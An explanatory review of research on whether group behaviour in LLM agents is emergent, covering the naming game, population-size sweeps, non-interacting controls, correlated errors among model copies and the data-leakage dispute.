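# Varying population size to test whether group behaviour in AI agents is emergent

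## What does it mean for a group of AI agents to behave emergently, and why change its size?

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, respond to text with text. Companies and researchers now run them in groups, where one model's output becomes part of another's input, for work in finance, energy, defence and social media. Such groups can behave in ways that no member does alone. They may settle on a common word for something, lean toward one of two equally good options, or fail to agree at all. Researchers call such a pattern emergent when it comes from interactions between members. One way to test whether a pattern is emergent is to run the same agents in groups of different sizes and see whether the pattern changes.

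### Agents, memory and interaction

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as something that performs actions, observes their effects and uses the feedback to adapt what it does next. An LLM agent consists of a language model and a harness, which is ordinary code wrapped around the model. The harness writes the text that the model receives (the prompt), reads the answer and keeps track of what has happened so far. The model retains nothing from one call to the next, so for an agent to "remember" that it picked the word Q last round while its partner picked M, the harness has to write that into the next prompt.

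Playing with other agents does not change the model's weights, the internal numbers set by training. *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a basic difference from older multi-agent systems, whose agents began with no knowledge and adjusted their weights as they played. An LLM agent begins with what it learned from human text and adapts only through its prompt. If the harness deletes the record of past rounds, the agent may lose that adaptation.

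Interaction means that what one agent outputs changes what another agent later reads. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) studied how posts spread. Each agent read how many of the accounts it follows had shared a post, say 2 of 10, and answered yes or no to sharing it too. Those counts came from other agents' decisions in the same run, so the agents were interacting, even though they had no memory of their own earlier answers. In other studies, an experimenter simply types into the prompt that ten others chose A. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of 576 simulation studies of LLM groups, classifies this design as a single agent reacting to fixed text.

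Population size, written N, is the number of agents that can interact in one run. It can differ from the number that meet at one time. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), a study of social norms among LLM agents, varies the two separately. In the game described below, agents always meet in pairs, whether N is 4 or 10,000.

### What "emergent" means in this literature

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, call behaviour emergent when purely local interactions lead to coordination across the whole population, with no central institution directing it. They note that this definition is strict. Many researchers also call behaviour emergent when agents are rewarded for group-wide agreement, or when each agent sees a tally of everyone's choices. But an experiment with such a reward cannot test whether local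 incentives are enough to produce agreement.

Researchers usually trace the idea to *More Is Different*, an essay by the physicist Philip Anderson (1972) whose title has become a motto in the field. Anderson accepted that all matter obeys the same basic laws, but he denied that anyone could start from those laws and work out how large collections of particles behave. One of his examples is a crystal. The laws that govern its atoms are the same at every point in space, yet the atoms arrange themselves in a particular repeating pattern. He observed that large systems usually have less symmetry than the laws that govern them. Similarly, a group of players can end up using only one of two words even though the rules of their game favour neither.

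For experiments, a more workable criterion is that a group-level pattern is emergent if interaction produces it and if pooling the answers of the same number of isolated agents would not. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, draws much the same line between a mere collection of agents and an integrated collective. Nothing in the criterion requires the agents to follow new rules once they are in a group. As Baumann and Starnini point out, an LLM agent that receives the same prompt behaves the same way in a test as in a population, which nobody can assume of people in a laboratory. What interaction changes is which prompts the agents receive. (Whether a pattern made in this way is really new, or was in the model's responses all along, is a matter of dispute.)

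### The naming game, followed through six pairings

Much of the evidence on group size comes from the naming game, a simple model of how conventions form. A convention is one of several equally good options that a whole group has come to use. Researchers had long used the game in computer models and with human volunteers before Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran it with LLM agents in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*.

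At each step a program draws two agents at random. Each agent's prompt contains the rules, the permitted words in shuffled order, and a record of that agent's last few rounds (usually five): its own word, its partner's word, the payoff and a running score. Each agent then names a word without seeing the other's current choice. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they differ. The program adds the result to both records, dropping the oldest round once a record is full. The prompt describes a game between "Player 1" and "Player 2". It contains no hint that a larger group exists or that the partner changes, and no points depend on the group's overall behaviour.

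In this example, four agents choose between two words, Q and M. The sequence below is invented, but whenever an agent chooses from memory, it makes the more likely choice, based on probabilities that Flint Ashery and colleagues measured for Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024. In the memory column, "Q/M" means the agent said Q and its partner said M.

| Step | Agents | Memory before choosing | Words chosen | Payoff to each |
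|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | both empty | Q and M | −50 |
| 2 | 3 and 4 | both empty | M and M | +100 |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | agent 1: Q/M; agent 3: M/M | M and M | +100 |
| 4 | 1 and 4 | agent 1: Q/M, M/M; agent 4: M/M | M and M | +100 |
| 5 | 2 and 3 | agent 2: M/Q; agent 3: M/M, M/M | Q and M | −50 |
| 6 | 2 and 4 | agent 2: M/Q, Q/M; agent 4: M/M, M/M | M and M | +100 |

With empty memories, agents choose almost evenly between Q (49.2%) and M (50.8%). After that, their choices depend on their records of earlier rounds. Agent 1 has just lost points by saying Q to a partner who said M, and an agent with that record picks M next time in 95% of cases. Agent 3 has just won with M and repeats it in 99% of cases. Agent 2's only record is a failure with M against Q, so at step 5 it almost certainly says Q, but the others are now choosing M. After this second failure, it picks M with a probability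 of 85%.

After six pairings, every agent has played three times, and each used M in its latest game. The agreement could still break down, since agent 3's latest record is a mismatch and might make it less likely to repeat M. Still, a group-wide pattern has formed among agents whose prompts never mentioned a group. That pattern is largely the result of chance at step 2. If agents 3 and 4 had both happened to say Q, each would almost certainly have repeated Q at its next meeting, and Q would have had the head start.

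### Individual bias and collective bias

Experiments of this kind often measure individual bias, which is an agent's preference for one option before it has interacted with anyone. Researchers measure it by giving the model the prompt with an empty history thousands of times and counting the answers. The 50.8% for M above comes from 10,000 such trials and is not statistically distinguishable from an even split.

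Collective bias is a group's tendency, over many runs, to settle on one option more often than on its equivalents. One run cannot reveal it, because a group that agrees on one of two options through a fair process will still end on M half the time. The experimenter has to clear the agents' memories and restart the group many times. Most of the 2024 experiments used 40 runs, and the later simulations in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000. "Bias" in both senses means only an uneven preference between options that the game treats as equal, although the later study deliberately used socially loaded pairs such as "man" and "woman".

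### Three places a group pattern can come from

Suppose that 24 agents play the game and all end up saying M. Interaction may have led them to agree, as in the six pairings, but the model's training could also explain it. When Flint Ashery and colleagues offered agents the whole alphabet, agents with no memory already chose A overwhelmingly, and the groups then settled on A. Social influence isn't needed to explain that result.

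Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, make a subtler argument that training could explain the agents' behaviour. Models have probably been trained on research about coordination games, so the agents may recognise the game and reproduce its known result. Barrie and Törnberg showed the game's rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what the set-up resembled. Most models identified a coordination game and the best move after a match, which is to repeat the word, but they were less accurate in predicting how the game would converge.

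Flint Ashery and colleagues reply that recognition does not get a whole group to agree. All the models they questioned took the prompt to describe a game against a single opponent, and the strategy that models recommend for such a game is to keep using the first word that works. In a larger group, that strategy would prevent agreement. If agents 1 and 2 match on Q, agents 3 and 4 match on M, and all four keep the word that worked, no common word ever forms. This seems right about agreement across the group. But training still plays a part, because an agent's habit of switching to its partner's word after a mismatch can only come from training and the prompt. The useful question is whether training and the prompt would have produced the same pattern if the agents had never met.

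The wording of a prompt can produce behaviour that looks like a social effect. *The PIMMUR Principles* includes a rerun of a fake-news experiment that originally prompted agents to display confirmation bias, the human tendency to believe what fits one's existing beliefs. Without that line in the prompt, the share of agents believing the false story fell from about 56% to 33%, so a large part of the apparent social effect came from agents following an instruction.

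It is harder to say how common this is. For the same audit, six recent models read the instructions from the collected studies. They judged that 50.6% of them steered the agents excessively, and correctly inferred the purpose of the experiment in 65.2% of cases. The steering figure is less reliable because the models agreed only moderately with human reviewers on a sample that both checked. The models tended to count personality descriptions as steering where the reviewers did not.

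Watching the group of 24 will not show which explanation is correct. All its members run on the same model with the same instructions, so they would behave similarly even if they had never interacted. A strong preference from training, a leading phrase in the prompt, or a chance majority that spread through the group can each lead all 24 to choose M.

### From one comparison to a size sweep

The common remedy is to compare the behaviour of one agent alone with that of a group. According to Flint and colleagues, the vast majority of studies that look for such differences use a group of one fixed size. This comparison is useful because it can show that behaviour differs between the two sizes, as when a lone agent splits evenly between Q and M but groups of 24 end on M in nine runs out of ten.

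But comparing only two population sizes doesn't show how the lean toward M changes with size. The lean might already be at full strength in a pair, grow a little with each added agent, or be absent until the group reaches some threshold. It might also point toward Q in groups of six before it reverses. Nor does the comparison show what groups of 200 or 10,000 would do. Flint and colleagues found that the direction of a preference can change with size. Given the words "straight" and "gay", single Llama 3.1 agents prefer "straight", while groups of six or more favour "gay". Andrea Baronchelli, the study's senior author, concluded in a university press release by Quadir that "you have to sweep the range" of population sizes.

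A size sweep repeats an experiment at many group sizes while keeping everything else as constant as possible, including the model, the instructions, the payoffs, the length of memory and the way the program pairs agents. The model's training does not change when the group grows from 4 agents to 400. In the naming game, the instructions don't change either, because they never mention the group. If training and instructions alone decided what agents say, each agent would answer the same way in a large group as in a small one. If the answers change, the cause must be something that changed when agents were added, and the obvious candidate is the history of encounters in each agent's prompt.

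Pooled answers vary with group size N even among agents that never interact, because an average over many agents is steadier than an average over few, so the proper comparison at each size is with the same number of isolated agents. *Same Contacts, Different Rooms* (2026) notes that changing a group's size also changes how often each pair of agents meets. If every agent reads a summary of the whole group, increasing N changes the prompt as well. Behaviour that stays the same across group sizes could still depend on interaction, since two agents may be enough to produce the whole effect.

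The number of model calls used to limit such sweeps, because every choice by every agent requires one. Flint and colleagues avoided this by measuring the response policy, which is the probability that an agent picks each word given each possible memory. With two words, a remembered round can take only four forms (Q/Q, Q/M, M/Q or M/M), so an agent that remembers up to five rounds can be in 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 states. The researchers extracted the model's probabilities for every state once, and simulated agents then drew their words from the stored values. The results closely matched those from groups of agents that called the model directly, and the researchers could then run the game with anything from two agents to a million.

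## Which effects of group size would appear even if the agents never interacted?

The baseline for a size sweep is what the same number of isolated agents would produce, and an experimenter can calculate most of it with elementary probability. To get a group result, the experimenter has to combine many answers into one, for example by taking the majority, by averaging, or by checking whether any agent did a certain thing. Each of these rules is affected by the number of answers.

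### Majorities, rare events and averages

Suppose that each agent picks A with probability 0.55 and B otherwise, without seeing any other answer, and that the group's choice is whatever most agents picked. (Odd group sizes avoid ties.) With three agents, A wins if all three pick it (0.55³ ≈ 0.166) or if exactly two do (3 × 0.55² × 0.45 ≈ 0.408), so it wins about 57% of the time. For any odd N, if p is the probability that one agent picks A, the chance that A wins is the sum of

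C(N, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

over every k greater than N/2, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose which k agents pick A. With p = 0.55 this gives:

| N | Chance that the majority picks A | Share of agents picking A in about two-thirds of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | – |
| 25 | 69% | 45–65% |
| 101 | 84% | 50–60% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 53–57% |

The agents in every row are the same. Each picks A 55% of the time, so the average share choosing A is 55% at every group size, and only the scatter around that average shrinks as the group grows. With 25 agents, the share often falls below one half by chance and B wins, whereas with 1,001 agents this almost never happens. Lone agents therefore choose A 55% of the time and groups of a thousand choose it almost every time without any contact between the agents, though the difference could be mistaken for a striking collective effect.

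This is the arithmetic behind the jury theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states that if voters are independent and each is right more than half of the time, the majority's chance of being right rises with the size of the jury and approaches certainty. The same arithmetic applies to a preference between two words, where neither choice is right. For choices among more than two options, *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proves that as N grows, the most common answer converges on the option each agent is most likely to give, even if each gives it less than half of the time.

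A sharper majority does not mean that all the agents agree. Four isolated agents with p = 0.55 are unanimous in about 13% of runs, and 25 of them in about one run in three million. So when every member of a sizeable group says the same word, the majority effect doesn't explain it. Either each agent already had a very strong preference, or the agents influenced one another.

A rare event is more likely to occur at least once in a larger group, even if the agents never interact. If each agent independently ignores an instruction with probability p, the chance that at least one of N agents does so is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With p = 0.01, that is 10% for ten agents, 63% for a hundred and nearly 100% for a thousand. The chance passes one half at N = 69. An experimenter who tested only groups of 10 and 1,000 might well say that the group "becomes unreliable at scale", even though each agent is equally reliable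 in both.

Large groups will look more predictable than small ones because their average answers vary less from run to run. If single answers have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of σ, the average of N independent answers has a standard deviation of σ/√N, so halving the spread takes four times as many agents. The most extreme results in a sweep of group sizes will therefore tend to come from the smallest groups.

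The average settles on the model's own typical answer, which may be far from the truth. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, gave ten models rough estimation problems, where answers can easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Repeated answers from one model to one question had a standard deviation of about 0.75 orders of magnitude, which averaging over 30 copies would cut to about 0.14. But averaging removed only about 6% of the error, because it could not reduce the gap of about two orders of magnitude between the models' typical answers and the reference values.

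### When isolated copies make the same mistakes

The calculations so far treat the agents' answers as independent, but isolation alone does not make them independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against assuming that it does. Jurors who never influence one another may still err together because they heard the same misleading witness. Copies of one language model may also err together because they share their training, their instructions and usually the question.

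How much this matters depends on whether the experiment uses one prompt or many. If every copy receives the same fixed prompt, each answer is an independent random draw from the same probabilities, and the table above applies. The answers become correlated when the experimenter pools results over different questions. If a model answers one question correctly 95% of the time and another only 5% of the time, thirty copies will nearly all be right on the first and nearly all be wrong on the second. Across both questions, if one copy is right, the others are much more likely to be right too, even though no copy has seen another's answer. The majority is right half of the time, the same as a single copy.

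The standard measure here is the correlation ρ between two agents' correctness, which runs from 0 for independent answers to 1 for agents that are always right or wrong together. For copies of one model, Fortuna and Bertalanič show that ρ equals the variance of the success rate across questions, divided by p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the average success rate. It thus measures how unevenly difficult the questions are. In the two-question example it is 0.2025/0.25 = 0.81. From ρ comes an effective number of agents, meaning the size of a fully independent group whose average would be just as steady:

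N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

As N grows, the effective number of independent agents approaches a limit of 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.81, thirty copies are equivalent to about 1.2 independent agents, and a million copies would be too.

Results from real models are close to those from this invented one. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 13 open-weight models, with between 3 and 20 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. ρ ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 across the models, so 30 copies were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.53 independent agents. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, going from 2 voters to 30 raised accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. The chance that at least one copy was right rose much more, from 34.3% for a single agent to 54.4% for thirty. Even that is far below what the simple formula predicts. If the copies failed independently,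 all thirty would miss the same question only about three times in a million.

Correlation can also flatten the majority curve. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) approximates a correlated vote by replacing N with N_eff in the bell-curve formula for a majority. If each agent picks A 55% of the time and ρ is a modest 0.1, A's chance of winning under this approximation is 61% at N = 25 and 62% at both 101 and 1,001. Isolated agents can therefore produce a steep curve or a nearly level one, depending on the correlation.

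Agents' errors can be correlated even when the agents run on different models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge the logical relation between pairs of sentences, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 human annotators. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. Kohli also simulated nine independent voters with the same individual error patterns, allowing for the difficulty of each item. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time and the real one 72%. None of the judges had seen another's verdict, so a 22-point gap between a real panel and a simulated independent one can arise without any interaction. An experiment testing for emergence therefore needs answers from real isolated agents as its control, because formulas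 that assume independent voters can't account for this gap.

### The non-interacting control

Psychologists faced the same problem when studying people. Shaw gave three puzzles to five groups of four students and to 21 students working alone, and social scientists often cited the experiment as proof that groups solve problems better than individuals. In *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, Lorge and Solomon (1955) calculated how well the groups would have done if a group succeeded whenever at least one member could solve the puzzle alone. Three of the 21 individuals solved the first puzzle, so the predicted success rate for groups of four is 1 − (1 − 3/21)⁴ = 46%. Three of the five groups solved it, or 60%. For the third puzzle, the prediction was 33% and the result was 40%. Neither difference was large enough to reject the idea that the groups' advantage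 came only from having more members.

The second puzzle did contradict the model, since no individual solved it and three of the five groups did. But five groups is a tiny sample, and the model's predicted group success rate is always zero when the estimated individual rate is zero. Researchers still use the method of comparing a group with the pooled results of the same number of people working alone.

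For LLM agents, a non-interacting control consists of N copies of the agent that never see one another, with their outputs combined by the same rule as the group's, such as taking the majority. The experimenter keeps the model, instructions, settings and number of runs the same and removes only the text that comes from other agents. Repeating this at every size gives one curve for the groups and one for the controls, and only the difference between them can be due to interaction. In the naming game, the simplest control is to ask N agents with empty memories for one word each and record which word is more common. Similarly, Choi and colleagues compare five-agent debates with a majority vote over the same agents' first answers.

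The control does not require N new model calls for each run. Fortuna and Bertalanič stored up to 90 independent answers per question and drew teams of every size from the store. Across 650 combinations of model, task and team size, their predicted voting accuracy differed from the observed accuracy by an average of 0.48 percentage points. Each team's answers must all be to the same question, because mixing questions would destroy the correlation and bring back the error that Kohli measured.

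A harder decision is how much to let the isolated agents do. Agents in a group usually answer more than once and read more text, and either could change their answers without any social influence. Bertalanič and Fortuna therefore gave some agents their own earlier answer in the place where other agents' answers would have appeared. On difficult arithmetic problems, a small model called Qwen2.5-7B was right about 10% of the time at first. Reading other agents' answers raised that by 16.4 points, but rereading its own raised it by 18.2. A control that stopped after the first answer would have credited the whole gain to interaction. (The two researchers also tried feeding in other agents' answers to unrelated questions, which had much the same effect as an agent's own answer.)

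When a task makes no sense for an agent working alone, the group's own records can provide a control. Riedl had agents propose numbers that together had to match a hidden total, and told them only whether the sum was too high or too low. In early runs with GPT-4.1 and groups of 3 to 15 agents, each additional agent lowered the odds of success by about 8%. We can't tell from that decline whether the agents were adjusting to one another or only interfering with one another. To find out, Riedl shifted the agents' recorded guesses in time relative to each other in the later experiments. This preserves each agent's own sequence of guesses but breaks the alignment between agents, so any sign of coordination that is just as strong in the shifted data is spurious.

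### Removing behaviour as well as interaction

A more drastic baseline removes the agents' decisions altogether. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, applied it to EconAgent, a simulated economy in which each household is an LLM agent that decides every month whether to work and how much to consume. EconAgent had attracted attention because it reproduced two regularities of real economies. One is Okun's law, which says that unemployment tends to be high when output is low, with a published correlation of −0.918 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relation). The other is the Phillips curve, which says that inflation tends to be low when unemployment is high, with a correlation of −0.619.

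Itkin rebuilt the economy's market rules and let a coin flip decide whether each household worked. Output and unemployment still followed Okun's law, with a correlation of −0.998, which was stronger than with the language model. The simulation calculates output almost directly from the number of households at work (a straight-line fit explains 99.6% of the variation), so output and unemployment have to move in opposite directions. Itkin concludes that reproducing Okun's law in this economy "validates nothing".

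The Phillips curve depends on what the households do. The simulation has no direct link from employment to wages, and the relation emerges only if households are more willing to work when prices are rising. Itkin replaced the language model with a simple statistical imitation of a household. The correlation was about −0.57 when the imitation copied a policy with that tendency, and the Phillips curve disappeared when it copied a policy without it.

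Although this effect is genuine, much of its dependence on size comes from averaging. In Itkin's simulations, the correlation strengthened from −0.29 with 20 households to −0.86 with 500. With imitations fitted to the decisions of a DeepSeek model, it went from −0.34 to −0.61. Each household responded to prices in the same weak, noisy way at every size, and adding households cancelled more of the noise. Someone who compared only the smallest and largest economies could easily conclude that large economies develop a regularity that small ones lack.

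The coin-flip test removes the model's preferences and reactions along with any contact between agents, so it identifies patterns that follow from the simulation's bookkeeping. A pattern that disappears under coin flips, as the Phillips curve does, depends on some behaviour, but that behaviour could still be each household responding separately to prices. A non-interacting control could test for interaction by feeding households a prerecorded series of prices, so that no household's decisions affect what the others see.

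### Patterns that isolated agents cannot produce

Some results under majority choice point to interaction more directly, provided that there are two options and every agent gets the same prompt.

Isolated agents that are exactly neutral produce no group preference. If p = 0.5, the majority picks A and B equally often at every odd N. Exact neutrality is hard to establish, however. The naming-game agents chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with an even split but could also reflect a true preference. If 50.8% is the true rate, a majority of isolated agents would favour M 53% of the time at N = 25, 69% at N = 1,001 and about 95% at N = 10,001. A bias too small to detect in one agent can therefore decide most majorities in a very large group. Small groups give a much safer test of whether a group preference comes from interaction. For 25 isolated agents to produce a majority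 for M in nine runs out of ten, each would have to choose M about 62% of the time, and a preference that strong would be obvious in 10,000 trials.

A reversal is even stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on proving neutrality. If lone agents prefer A, a majority vote among isolated agents is more likely to favour A than B at every odd group size. Every set of votes that A wins becomes a win for B if the As and Bs are swapped. The swapped set is less likely than the original because it contains more of the less likely answer. So pooling cannot have caused the reversal between "straight" and "gay" in the word-pair experiments.

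A common prompt is essential here because, if the prompt varies between runs, the majority's preference can reverse as the group grows, even without interaction. Suppose that in a third of the runs the wording leads every agent to pick A, and that in the remaining runs each agent picks A with probability 0.4. Single agents then pick A 60% of the time, but a majority of 25 isolated agents picks A in only 44% of runs, and a majority of 1,001 in 33%. This is because, in the remaining runs, a majority for B becomes more likely as the group grows, and is almost certain with 1,001 agents. Experimenters who vary the wording, or give agents different personalities from run to run, need to analyse each version separately.

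The rule for combining answers can also create an effect of group size. If a group counts as choosing A whenever at least one member does, and each agent picks A 30% of the time, 51% of pairs will count as choosing A.

Finally, individual answers may start to change at some group size, which cannot happen to isolated agents with a fixed prompt. Suppose each agent chooses A 55% of the time in groups of 5 and 80% of the time in groups of 50. Majority voting can't explain this change, since it affects only the combined result. Testing for the change requires a record of each agent's answer, but many studies keep only the winning option. It also requires a prompt that stays the same as N changes.

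### Why a flat curve does not rule out emergence

Size effects can appear without interaction, and interaction can also change behaviour without producing a size effect. Suppose agents pick A half of the time when alone but always pick A after reading another agent's answer. If every member of a group reads at least one other answer before choosing, a pair picks A every time, and so does a group of a thousand. A sweep from N = 2 upward would then show a flat line, even though the behaviour depends entirely on interaction. Dependence on size is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence, and it is informative only when compared with a control. A sweep should also include a single agent, because it would otherwise miss an effect that is already complete in a pair.

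In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiments, the gain from revision barely changed with group size. After the first round, agents could read their teammates' answers and revise their own. On GSM8K, accuracy rose by 26.5 percentage points with one teammate and by 26.6 with twenty-nine. One teammate may provide all the available help. Or the gain may come from a second attempt at the problem, which seems plausible because the prompt made agents state an answer before explaining it. A lone agent allowed to write five times as much text improved by 12.4 points, which is some evidence for the second explanation. The study had no condition in which agents revised without teammates, so its results fit both explanations. The arithmetic experiment with Qwen2.5-7B did include that condition, and rereading their own answers helped agents at least as much as reading other agents' answers.

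## Do groups of every size form shared conventions, and is interaction the reason?

LLM agents that play the naming game nearly always end up sharing a word, both in pairs and in groups of ten thousand. The reason is harder to establish, because the models' training data probably includes descriptions of similar games, and the agents might be reproducing a result from that data.

### Twenty-four agents and ten letters

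Flint Ashery and colleagues published their main experiment in *Science Advances* in May 2025. Each group consisted of 24 copies of one of four models, all now old: Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The rules, payoffs and five-round memory were the same as in the six pairings above, but agents chose from ten letters.

The program shuffled the list of letters for each agent at every turn, so the agents could not agree just by all picking the first one. The prompt told agents to think step by step, but also to name a letter before giving a reason, and the program cut off each answer after six tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The agents therefore chose without writing out any reasoning about what kind of game they were in.

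Matches were rare at first because two agents picking evenly among ten letters match only one time in ten. Several letters stayed about equally common for a while, and then one quickly displaced the others. The researchers measured time in population rounds. Larger groups have more pairings per round, so each agent plays equally often per round, on average, at any group size. With three of the models, the whole group was using one letter by about round 15. Llama 2, the oldest, took longer. The researchers collected 40 runs each with Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, 27 with Claude and 20 with Llama 2. The winning letter varied from run to run, though some letters won more often than others.

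Pooling isolated answers would almost never give this result. Agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 2 showed no detectable preference among the ten letters when their memories were empty. If 24 such agents each picked a letter evenly and independently, all of them would pick the same one about once in 10²³ tries. Even if the test missed a real preference and each agent picked one letter 20% of the time, the chance of all 24 picking that letter would be about 2 in 10¹⁷. With these two models, at least, the agents must have influenced one another.

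This experiment provides less evidence about size. Groups of 200 agents also agreed, after a similar number of population rounds, but Flint Ashery and colleagues ran that check only with Llama 3. They also offered Llama 3 all 26 letters, and the groups agreed again, but lone agents already favour A in this variant, so the result is little evidence that interaction caused the agreement.

Flint and colleagues later tested a much wider range of group sizes, starting from pairs, by simulating agents from stored response policies. They used four models (GPT-4o, Phi-4, Qwen's QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1) and eleven pairs of words. The groups reached agreement in every run, except with three combinations of model and word pair. Large groups of Llama agents often failed to agree on "old" or "young" and on "less" or "more", and small groups of Qwen agents failed to agree on "husband" or "wife" in a few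 runs.

### Agreement among agents with no training

Agents that were not trained on any text can also form conventions. In the minimal naming game, which Baronchelli and other researchers introduced in 2006, each agent is just a list of words. *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions* (Centola and Baronchelli, 2015) describes the rules. All lists start empty. At each step, one agent speaks and another hears. The speaker says a random word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the hearer's list already contains the word, both agents delete all their other words. If not, the hearer adds the word.

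Suppose agents 1 and 2 have settled on Q, and agents 3 and 4 on M. Agent 1 says Q to agent 3, which now has both words on its list. If agent 3 next hears Q from agent 2, the words match and it drops M, but if it hears M from agent 4 first, it drops Q. An undecided agent is more likely to hear the more common word next, so a small lead tends to grow until every list contains the same single word.

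The number of rounds this takes grows with the square root of N, so a group of 2,400 needs about ten times as many as a group of 24. If agents only copied the last word they heard, nothing would amplify a small lead, so the number of rounds would grow in proportion to N and the larger group would need about a hundred times as many.

When the minimal game is adapted to ten letters, success rises in much the same way as in the LLM groups. The square-root rule predicts that 200 agents would need almost three times as many rounds as 24, but Llama 3 groups of the two sizes took similar numbers of rounds. This comparison is loose because the rule describes a game in which agents invent words freely, so a larger group starts with more competing words, while the LLM agents had a fixed list at every size.

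Local interaction is enough to produce a convention in the minimal game, but this result doesn't establish that LLM groups reach theirs in the same way.

### The same game with people

Centola and Baronchelli ran the game with human volunteers recruited online. Each player saw a photograph of a face and had 20 seconds to type a name for it. Two players who typed the same name earned 50 cents each, and a mismatch cost them 25 cents each. They then saw each other's answers and moved on to new partners, without knowing how many people were playing.

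In some trials, anyone could be paired with anyone else. In groups of 24, everyone was using the same name after 20 to 22 rounds (a round is N/2 pairings in a group of N, so each person plays once on average). Groups of 48 also reached a shared name, as did the single group of 96, on a similar timescale, even though its members typed 120 different names during the trial. In a survey after five of the trials, players' guesses about the size of their group did not differ significantly between conditions.

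In other trials, each player could meet only four others, connected in a ring or at random. These groups of 24 and 48 players never agreed on a name. At most 45% of the players used the most popular name, and on average about a third did. So with people, who could meet whom mattered far more than group size.

These failures partly reflect when the trials stopped, since most lasted 25 to 30 rounds. In Centola and Baronchelli's simulations with 48 agents, agents on a random network agreed after about 180 rounds, and agents on a ring after more than 1,000. On a ring, the required number of rounds grows with the square of the number of agents. If an experimenter ran rings of many sizes for the same number of rounds, the larger groups would seem unable to agree, although they would have agreed eventually.

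About 95% of the players' choices were consistent with the minimal game's rules. When the researchers simulated agents that followed the rules 95% of the time and otherwise chose at random, the groups behaved just like those in the original model.

### The data-leakage objection

In the City St George's university announcement *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help*, lead author Ariel Flint Ashery concluded that what the LLM agents "do together can't be reduced to what they do alone". Barrie and Törnberg dispute this on two grounds.

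One of their objections is to a line in the published code that, as in the minimal game, reduces an agent's list of words to the one that just matched. They argue that, with such a rule, it is trivial that the agent keeps using that word.

Their main objection is data leakage, meaning that a model's training data already contained the material used to test it. The 2015 experiment and many papers on the naming game were available to train on. As evidence, they cite the test described earlier, which asked 14 models what theory the set-up resembled and how best to play. GPT-4.1 classified the answers, and the two researchers checked its classifications by hand. Many of the models also predicted that the game would converge.

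Barrie and Törnberg therefore conclude that the groups would look the same whether the agents were organising themselves or reproducing text from their training data. They doubt that disguising the words would help, because a model could still recognise the payoffs. To be convinced that the agents were organising themselves, they would want either a completely new game or strict control over the training data.

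The objection about the code is easier to answer. In their reply, Flint Ashery and colleagues defend the rule as a standard part of the naming game. Flint and colleagues later describe simulations that answer the objection more directly. Each agent has only a record of its recent rounds and can pick any available word each time. The groups still agree, even though no step deletes words from a list.

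The reply's first argument about data leakage is the one given earlier, that the models treated the game as one against a single opponent and recommended a strategy that would keep a larger group from agreeing. Flint Ashery and colleagues asked eight models the question about opponents five times each, and all 40 answers were the same. When GPT-4.1 predicted "rapid convergence" in Barrie and Törnberg's test, it also described two players who find a common word and keep it.

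The researchers also argue that agents respond to what happens in the game. A small minority of agents that always use another word can overturn an established convention, which would be impossible if the others were following a script. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents that started in full agreement on Q switched to M even without such a minority.

I think this switch is the hardest result to explain as recall. In the minimal game, agreement is permanent because an agent can only say words on its list. The usual advice for coordination games is to keep a convention that works. An agent recalling either the game or this advice would have stayed with Q.

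The other arguments are less conclusive. A model's answers to questions about a game may have little to do with how it plays, which weakens the evidence from asking about opponents as much as the evidence from asking about theories. The published work also describes responding to a partner's choices, so a model could have learned that habit from the literature without learning any particular outcome.

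### Is "repeat what worked" enough?

The results for Llama 3.1 show that agreement doesn't follow automatically, even if training supplied the habit of repeating a successful word.

With two words, Q and M, Flint Ashery and colleagues found that an agent whose first round was a match repeated its word 99.4% of the time. After a first-round mismatch, it switched to its partner's word 97.3% of the time. If agents always followed these two habits, an agent that said Q and a partner that said M would swap words for their next rounds. The number of agents using each word would therefore never change. A group with twelve users of each word would stay evenly split, and two agents that began with different words would keep swapping them forever.

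Agreement therefore depends on departures from the two habits. An agent that has matched once on Q and then meets a partner saying M switches to M 93.6% of the time, while an agent that has matched once on M and then meets a partner saying Q switches only 84.1% of the time. When two such agents meet, the expected number saying M rises from one to 0.936 + (1 − 0.841) = 1.095. This tilt towards M is also one source of collective bias. Most models advised Barrie and Törnberg to repeat a success, but that advice doesn't distinguish between M and Q.

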